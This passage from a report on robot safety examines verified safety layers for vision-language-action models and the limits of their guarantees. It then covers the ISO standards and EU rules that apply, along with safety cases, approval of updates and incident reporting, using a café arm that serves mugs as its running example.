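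The paper describes another possible cause of the drop on long tasks. The layer can push the robot into positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically. A layer that enforces its limit perfectly can therefore still make the robot less reliable, so test results for the VLA model alone don't apply to the model with a layer.

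Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, moved the final decision into a network small enough to verify. In their system, FEARL, the large model reads the image and instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 neurons, combines these numbers with readings from a safety sensor and chooses the action. In one version, the large model is SmolVLA, the sensor is a laser scanner that measures 11 distances, and the actions are "turn left", "turn right" and "forward".

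The specification's conditions depend only on the sensor. For example, if the sensor detects something close in front, the small network must never choose "forward", whatever the large model outputs. A proof of this kind holds even when the large model is completely wrong about the scene. It also still holds after the large model is retrained, as long as the small network stays the same.

The verifier could not prove the small network safe everywhere. In the unproved region, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

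| Task | Share of inputs proved | Success: no shield → shield | Violations: no shield → shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D world | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor driving, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor driving, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor walking | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

With SmolVLA, the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions, but the success rate fell by 12 points. The share of replaced actions is therefore a poor measure of how much a safety layer reduces performance, because a few replacements at the wrong moment can make an episode fail. "Proved" has a statistical meaning here, as the verifier's target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the proved region is unsafe.

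On a real wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield and collisions in 27.8% of episodes without it. The robot's success rate was 61.1% in both cases. The difference in collisions is probably real, but 18 collision-free episodes are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%. All these robots were navigating, not handling objects, and a laser scanner measures the distance to a wall much more directly than any sensor measures the danger of a tilted mug.

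Other safety layers try to enforce rules that depend on meaning. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which uses the VLA model's attention to guide its filter, cites earlier work that applies barrier functions to semantic constraints. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), RoboGuard uses a language model to translate safety rules into formal logic. The survey puts this kind of reasoning in a slow loop that runs about once a second and geometric filters in a faster one. A gripper moving at 0.4 m/s travels about 40 cm between the slow checks.

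*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a barrier layer only to produce training data. The layer records how it would have corrected each command, the model trains on these corrections, and the robot then runs without the layer. This may well make the model safer, but without the layer there is no guarantee that the robot stays within the limit.

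### Does a proved layer make the robot safe?

A safety layer is meant to stop every dangerous command, so that the VLA model itself does not have to be proved safe. This argument assumes that the software and measurements are correct, that the limits cover the relevant harms, and that a safe action is always available. Some of these assumptions are much better supported than others.

Software correctness is the easiest guarantee to obtain. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 once took about 20 person-years, but *LEAP* notes that language models paired with Lean now produce machine-checked proofs. Such verification should therefore take much less labour. A speed limiter is a short program with a clear specification, so a team could now reasonably aim to prove that its output never exceeds the cap. The team could use the same methods to prove that the program running a VLA model never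 crashes with a memory error. But the network could still steer the gripper into a person's hand, because that behaviour comes from its parameters, and nobody has a specification for them.

The measurements are a much weaker point. Engineers can allow for an error of known size. If the measured distance may be wrong by 5 cm, they can raise the distance limit from 0.1 to 0.15 m, which lowers the speed cap at 0.5 m from 0.4 to 0.35 m/s. But no margin helps when the detector misses a hand altogether. If guests reach across the table 100 times a day and the detector misses one hand in 1,000, the safety layer will fail to account for a hand about once every ten days.

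A separate sensor that responds to any nearby object would avoid relying on the same camera and the same kind of network as the VLA model. (Whether it counts as safety-rated is a question for certification.) But a layer that keeps the arm 0.1 m away from everything would prevent it from picking up a mug. The layer therefore has to distinguish a mug from the hand next to it, which makes a layer that was meant to be simple depend on recognition again.

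A robot can also cause many harms without breaking a distance limit. An arm can pour hot coffee over a guest's lap from half a metre away, or hand someone a knife blade first at a speed and distance that would be fine for a spoon. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table, which their method does not cover because the safety sensor can't recognise it. Engineers can add limits on how far a mug tilts or which way a blade points, but the safety layer must then identify the object as a full mug or a knife.

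Safety limits can also conflict. Braking at 2 m/s², as in the Simplex example, tilts the surface of the coffee by about 11.5 degrees. In a mug 8 cm wide, the coffee rises about 0.8 cm on one side, even without sloshing. If the mug is filled to less than 0.8 cm below the rim, coffee will spill, possibly onto the person's hand. Braking half as hard would halve the rise but double the braking distance from 9 to 18 cm, so the safety layer would have to act earlier and interrupt the work more often. A proof about only the distance to the hand doesn't cover this trade-off.

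The last premise is that a safe action always exists. For an arm bolted to a table, stopping is usually safe enough, unless it is holding something like a full mug. A humanoid can't simply stop, because it stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, and cutting its power ends those corrections. Modelled as a rigid pole with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, a robot leaning by one degree would reach 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. It could collapse sooner if its knees went limp, and someone sitting beside it would have little time to move.

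A humanoid's safe fallback therefore has to be another controller, which keeps the robot balanced while it puts down its load and crouches or sits. This controller needs power, working sensors, free floor space and time. It also has to work despite whatever triggered it, such as a damaged leg or a slippery floor.

Verifying such a controller is also difficult. In the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA verified a network that balances a pole on a cart only after the team cut every range of starting conditions to 40% of its original width. For a two-link pendulum, it found a violation for one controller and reached no conclusion about the other. A walking robot has many more joints, and its feet make and break contact with the floor. Until engineers can verify a fallback controller for it, a safety layer that cuts a humanoid's power near people may prevent a collision but make the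 robot fall.

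## Certification: what an assessor would have to be shown

A proof about a safety layer does not settle whether the mug arm may work beside a café table. Somebody has to weigh the proof together with the sensors, the brakes, the test results and the plan for using the arm, and then take responsibility for a decision. In certification, the assessor does this, and the resulting certificate can cover:

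- a component, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm when anything comes close;
- a machine, here the arm with its gripper, controller and software;
- an installed application, meaning this arm at this table, with the stools and the tray where they are;
- a company's processes for designing, testing and changing its products.

Advertisements can blur what has been certified. In a robot sold "with certified safety", the only certified part may be a scanner. Even a certificate for the whole arm doesn't cover an installation that puts a child's head within reach of the elbow, and a certificate for the manufacturer's processes is only indirect evidence about any arm it builds.

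### Performance levels for safety functions

ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for protective controls on machines, grades each safety function from a to e. A safety function is something the machine does to reduce a risk, such as stopping when a hand comes within 0.22 m. The grade depends largely on how often the function fails dangerously, meaning in a way that would stop it from working when needed.

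| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The team finds the level the arm needs by asking how badly someone could get hurt, how often people come near the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury could be permanent and people are often nearby, the arm needs level d when they have a fair chance of avoiding the hazard and level e when they have almost none.

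Engineers calculate the rate from data about the parts rather than by running the arm for ten million hours. Suppose the stop has a single channel (one sensor, one relay, one brake) that fails dangerously once in 50 years on average. That is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is in the range for level c. The team then adds a second channel that can stop the arm by itself, and a daily test that finds a broken channel. The protection now fails mainly when one event, such as damp in a shared cabinet, disables both channels. If 2% of faults are of this kind, the rate is 0.02 × 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is in the range for level e. The standard also sets conditions on the circuit's structure, its self-tests and how the company develops the software.

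Every number in that calculation concerns faults in the protective system, not how often the VLA model chooses a bad movement. If the model sends the gripper towards a hand ten times a day, the stop has to trigger more often, but its level stays the same. A coffee spill doesn't count as a failure of the stop either, because the stop isn't designed to prevent spills.

The method also fails when the safety function is learned. If a hand-detecting network replaces the scanner and performs like the one in the previous section, it misses a hand about once every ten days in a café open 12 hours a day, or once every 120 operating hours. That is more than 8,000 times the highest rate allowed for level d, even though no part has broken. Most misses would hurt nobody, but the same is true of most hardware failures. ISO 13849-1 addresses software errors through rules for specifying, writing and reviewing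 code, but a network's misses don't come from its code.

### Robot standards, and what they ask of a learned policy

The applicable robot standard depends on where the robot works. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the installed application. The 2025 edition includes the contact limits for robots that share a space with workers, which ISO had previously published separately. Its requirements concern speed, force, separation and stopping, and they apply regardless of which program chooses the movements.

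The café arm falls outside it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a planned standard for features common to all robots, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that the public can't freely enter. A robot that serves guests is a service robot, so the relevant document is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revision of ISO 13482. According to its summary, it bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety, which includes performance levels.

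The relevant standard for humanoids is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, for which an ordinary emergency stop can be unsafe. But it applies only in industrial environments, and by Counterpoint's breakdown, factories and warehouses take fewer than one humanoid in five, so it would not cover most of the current market. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that the same humanoid can come under different standards on a production line and as a service robot, so a buyer has to decide how the robot will be used before choosing the standard.

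None of these would show an assessor how to judge a VLA model. The closest attempt is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, such as the hand detector, from conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, such as a scanner guarding the mug arm. It describes methods for both but, as a technical report, sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, would set them, according to its scope. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets* would regulate how companies plan, check and retire the data they use to train and test humanoids. Good records of this would help an assessor see what a model was trained on, but not how it behaves.

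| Document | Stage | Bearing on a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | published 2025 | limits around it |
| ISO 13482 revision (service robots) | final draft, mid-2026 | limits around it |
| ISO 25785-1 (balancing robots) | committee draft, mid-2026 | limits around it |
| ISO 25874 (common requirements) | working draft, mid-2026 | limits around it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety) | published 2024 | methods, no requirements |
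| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (its successor) | part 3 in committee draft, April 2026 | requirements for AI in or behind safety functions |
| ISO 26264-1 (humanoid datasets) | working draft, April 2026 | management of its data |

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the law that matters most for the mug arm is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, document how it did so, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Whether anyone outside the company checks this work depends on the product:

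- For machines that Annex I doesn't list, the manufacturer does the assessment itself.
- For those in Part B of the annex, which include devices that detect people, the manufacturer may do it alone only if it follows harmonised standards (those the EU has officially recognised) that cover every relevant requirement.
- For those in Part A, a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated, must always take part. It examines either a sample of the product, each unit, or the company's quality system.

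Part A has two entries for machine learning, one for safety components and one for systems embedded in machines. Both apply where the component or system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For an embedded system, the outside assessment does not cover the rest of the machine.

Robot arms aren't in the annex, so the manufacturer can do its own assessment of the mug arm if a VLA model chooses the arm's movements and a conventional scanner stops it. If a learned hand detector stops the arm instead, a notified body may have to examine that small network, but the manufacturer would still assess the VLA model, which has billions of parameters.

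The essential requirements still apply to the model, though. Errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. Nothing the machine is holding may fall or be ejected, and the manufacturer must protect people from hot material. Under a literal reading, an arm that drops one full mug in 500 fails. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. Nobody has yet had to decide how much room this leaves for a VLA model, because the rules don't apply until January.

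The manufacturer must also define the machine's intended use, identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, and assess the risks of both. This is difficult for a machine that accepts any sentence, because foreseeable misuse then includes requests such as "pass me that knife" and "hold this while I light it". If the machine counts as self-evolving and works with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its "defined task and movement space". Replacing free speech with a button for one fixed instruction, as a café does in the Q-DIG example, makes this much easier to show.

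### What "self-evolving" means

The European Union's regulation doesn't define the important term "self-evolving behaviour". A VLA model or hand detector normally stops learning before delivery, and its parameters stay fixed until the next update. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such frozen networks still count as self-evolving because learning made them unpredictable, regardless of when it happened. Intertek sells assessments, so this broad reading would bring it customers.

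The wording gives some support to the narrow reading. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from an "intended evolution" of the behaviour during the product's life, and another provision bans dangerous changes during a "learning phase". Both phrases suggest a machine that changes after sale. But the criteria for putting a product in Part A include uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risks, and that uncertainty is just as great for a frozen network. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives consider the meaning still open, so a cautious manufacturer would plan for assessment by a notified body.

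Guidance on the new law is running late. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that experts had reviewed about 670 existing standards for use under the law, and that participants worried about partial coverage of AI. The official guide to the regulation was unfinished in April and will not be binding. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards exist. For a VLA model, the state of science would presumably cover the kinds of study described in earlier sections, including those with unfavourable results.

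### How the amended AI Act treats machinery

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. For products, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Systems that only automate a task or make it more convenient no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

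The mug arm's VLA model only automates a task, but its failure can scald someone, so it seems to be a safety component. It still isn't high-risk as long as the arm has a conventional scanner, because then no law requires an outside assessment. If the manufacturer adds a learned system that watches for tilting mugs and stops the arm, that system has a safety purpose, so on the broad reading of "self-evolving" it needs a notified body and becomes high-risk. A manufacturer that leaves the spill risk to the VLA model therefore faces less outside scrutiny than one that tries to reduce it with a second network. The legislators can't have wanted this, but it seems to follow from the texts.

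The July amendment also took machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. Most of the duties for high-risk systems will apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation, once the European Commission has added them to that regulation's list of essential requirements. They must apply by 2 August 2028, which could leave a gap of 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body for occupational safety and standards, notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the change is meant to reorganise the duties rather than drop them, but that its effect depends on what the Commission writes.

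### The United States, China and NVIDIA's inspections

The United States has no general requirement that workplace robots be approved before sale. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards and to guard dangerous machinery, and companies usually point to voluntary standards, including the American version of ISO 10218, to show that they have done so. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, recommends voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding rules, but adds that Agility is not a neutral party. China has had a voluntary certification scheme for robots, the CR mark, since 2016.

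Private schemes provide some assessment. NVIDIA's Halos programme includes an inspection laboratory, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, that examines how other companies build NVIDIA's technology into their products. The accreditation is a reason to trust the laboratory's competence and procedures, but NVIDIA sells the chips and software involved and profits when its customers' robots reach the market. A Halos inspection could therefore give an assessor useful evidence, but it cannot replace an independent assessor.

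### A safety case for the mug arm

No standard lists the tests a VLA model must pass, so a manufacturer has to make its own safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, sets out what a safety case should cover but doesn't set pass marks or prescribe a technology. Companies following it should also choose measurements that will show, once the product is in use, when an assumption in the argument is no longer true.

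AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the learned component in six stages: defining the component's role, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Writing the safety requirements is manageable for a hand detector ("find at least 999 hands in 1,000 at distances up to 1 m"). For a VLA model, it raises the oracle problem, because someone has to define safe behaviour for every request a guest might make.

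In a short safety case for the mug arm, the top claim is that the arm injures people no more than once per million hours when working on this café's tables.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Does current evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The force limit and the stop work when someone needs them | calculation for level d, deliberate faults in the circuits | yes |
| 2. While the force limit works, a blow from the arm injures nobody | force measurements on a dummy hand and arm at every permitted speed | largely, though less so for faces and small children |
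| 3. The arm doesn't spill hot coffee on anyone | test episodes, failure searches, runtime monitor | no |
| 4. Stopping the arm causes no harm | braking tests with full and empty mugs | only with empty mugs |
| 5. The tests resemble use in this café | records of where guests leave mugs and what they ask for | partly, until habits change |
| 6. Claims 1 to 5 survive a model update | separation of the protective parts from the model | for 1 and 2 only |

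Claim 2 relies on limiting force instead of detecting hands, so it still holds if the robot fails to detect a hand. Claim 3 is the weak point. If the team allots half of the permitted injuries to scalds, it has to show fewer than one scald per two million hours. That takes about 6 million hours without a scald, which is more than any test programme will supply before launch.

The team can make the claim easier to support by changing what the arm does. Suppose every mug in the café weighs 350 g. A load sensor in the wrist weighs each mug after the arm lifts it by a centimetre, and a simple program makes the arm put down anything more than 20 g above or below 350 g, so staff have to clear the full mugs. Claim 3 then becomes "the arm never carries more than about 20 ml of coffee", and most of the evidence for it concerns a sensor and a few lines of code. The first centimetre of the lift can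 still tip a full mug, and a 150 g plastic cup holding 200 ml of tea also weighs 350 g, so the café would have to keep other cups off the table. But an assessor can check these points one by one, which nobody can do for "the model is careful with coffee".

The usual objection to safety cases is that the company writes the argument for its own product and looks for evidence that fits. This happened with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave later found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An assessor should therefore spend more time looking for claims missing from the table, such as one about broken glass, than checking the evidence for the claims it contains.

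### Only the protective functions, or the model too?

Engineers and regulators disagree about how much of such a case an assessor needs to examine. Some think the protective functions are enough, because they accept that a learned model will make mistakes and don't want safety to depend on how many. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes an Italian humanoid maker that combines AI and a touch-sensitive skin with independent safety-critical control systems. Its chief executive, Daniele Pucci, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from "a machine that is safe in the worst case". On this view, the assessor should concentrate on the parts that keep the machine safe in the worst case. This is also practical, because no method can establish a one-in-a-million failure rate for a VLA model, while a certificate for an independent stop remains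 valid after every retraining.

The other position starts from the harm a system could cause. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system's safety relevance depends partly on how much it influences a product's hazards, whatever its purpose. In the guidelines' example, a system makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that only schedules the heating isn't, because its failure leads to discomfort or a higher bill. The guidelines cover classification and don't prescribe how to test anything. Still, a VLA model controlling a robot that holds a full mug of coffee is much more like the first system than the second, and people who take this view would say that an assessor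 can't ignore the part of the robot that controls its movements.

The first position works when protective functions cover every serious harm, as the weight check and force limit nearly do for the mug arm. They don't for an arm that serves soup or hands out knives, because a wrong movement can cause a bad injury while staying within all the speed and distance limits. The second position is right that the model needs examining in those cases. Several hundred well-chosen trials can expose a model that fails one time in 50, but they can't show that a model scalds nobody in a million hours. An assessor could therefore use the trials to refuse a bad model, but should not accept a good result as grounds for relying on the model alone to protect guests from serious injury.

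### When an update needs new approval

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine after sale counts as a substantial modification if three things are true:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The result calls for new guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

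Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. (There is an exemption for private individuals who modify a machine for their own use.)

A routine model update that the manufacturer planned from the start doesn't meet the first condition, so it isn't a substantial modification, even if the new model behaves quite differently. The manufacturer remains responsible for keeping the arms it continues to produce in conformity as the design changes. If the café fine-tunes the model so that the arm can also pour coffee, the manufacturer didn't plan the change, and it creates a new hazard. If the remedy is a tilt limiter wired into the safety controls, the café becomes the legal manufacturer of its arm. If nobody can think of a protective device that would help, the third condition, read literally, isn't met, so the rule covers a less dangerous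 change but not this more dangerous one. Courts and authorities may well read the condition less literally.

The rules are stricter for retraining a hand detector that a notified body has approved. Under the usual EU type-examination procedure, the manufacturer must report any change that could affect conformity and get additional approval for it. Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but the European Commission told its expert group that products may need a supplementary certificate for the new AI requirements.

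The most practical option for the VLA model is probably to agree on an update plan in advance. American law already allows this for medical devices. Once the regulator has authorised a set of planned changes and the tests each must pass, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the mug arm could let the model's parameters change but freeze the force limit, the weight check and the permitted instruction. Each new version would have to pass the regression suite and then the ten-hour test for a 99% success rate, which requires handling 300 fresh mugs without a failure. With a new version every 103 days, the ten-hour tests would add up to around 35 hours a year. The plan is practical only because the frozen parts protect against the rare injuries. If the model had to protect against them, every version would need millions of hours of testing.

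The machine also has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software. An inspector visiting the café should therefore be able to check whether the version on the arm matches the one in the file.

### What incident reporting would add

Some harms will appear only in use, and one café can't recognise them. If the arm scalds someone ten times per million hours and works 12 hours a day, its owner will see one scald in about 23 years and think it was bad luck. Across 500 arms there would be about 22 a year, but somebody has to collect the reports to see the pattern. They also need the operating hours, because the same 22 scalds from half a million arms would mean a rate of one per 100 million hours, which is much better than the target.

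Current rules collect little of this. A European manufacturer must tell the authorities immediately if it has reason to think its machine breaks the rules and puts people at risk, but that duty depends on the manufacturer's own judgement. Member states also submit data on accidents, including close calls, but the contractor analysing the data for the European Commission found them inconsistent and short on detail. The data mostly cover accidents at work, and an attempt to add injuries from elsewhere failed because the databases didn't match. Some participants in the expert group also wanted the data to show whether the machine was at fault in each accident. In the United States, employers must report deaths within eight hours and hospital admissions within 24, but only for employees. Both systems are therefore more likely to record a scald if the injured person is a waiter rather than a guest.

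The AI Act takes a better approach. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to extend these duties to machinery by August 2028. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and a mug arm with a conventional scanner doesn't contain one. They also don't cover near misses, which would reveal a bad model version sooner.

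A report is also of limited use if nobody can reconstruct what happened. For self-evolving machines with some autonomy, the Machinery Regulation requires the company to keep records for a year of how software-based safety systems reached their decisions. Authorities can demand these records, but only to check conformity. The records need not include the VLA model's camera images, instruction or commands, because the model isn't a safety system. After a spill, an investigator might learn that the scanner behaved correctly but have no record of why the arm tilted the mug. A café chain could use its purchase contract to require the manufacturer to save the last minute of the model's inputs and outputs whenever the arm stops, drops something or touches a person. Engineers could also use that recording to rebuild the scene and add it to the regression suite.
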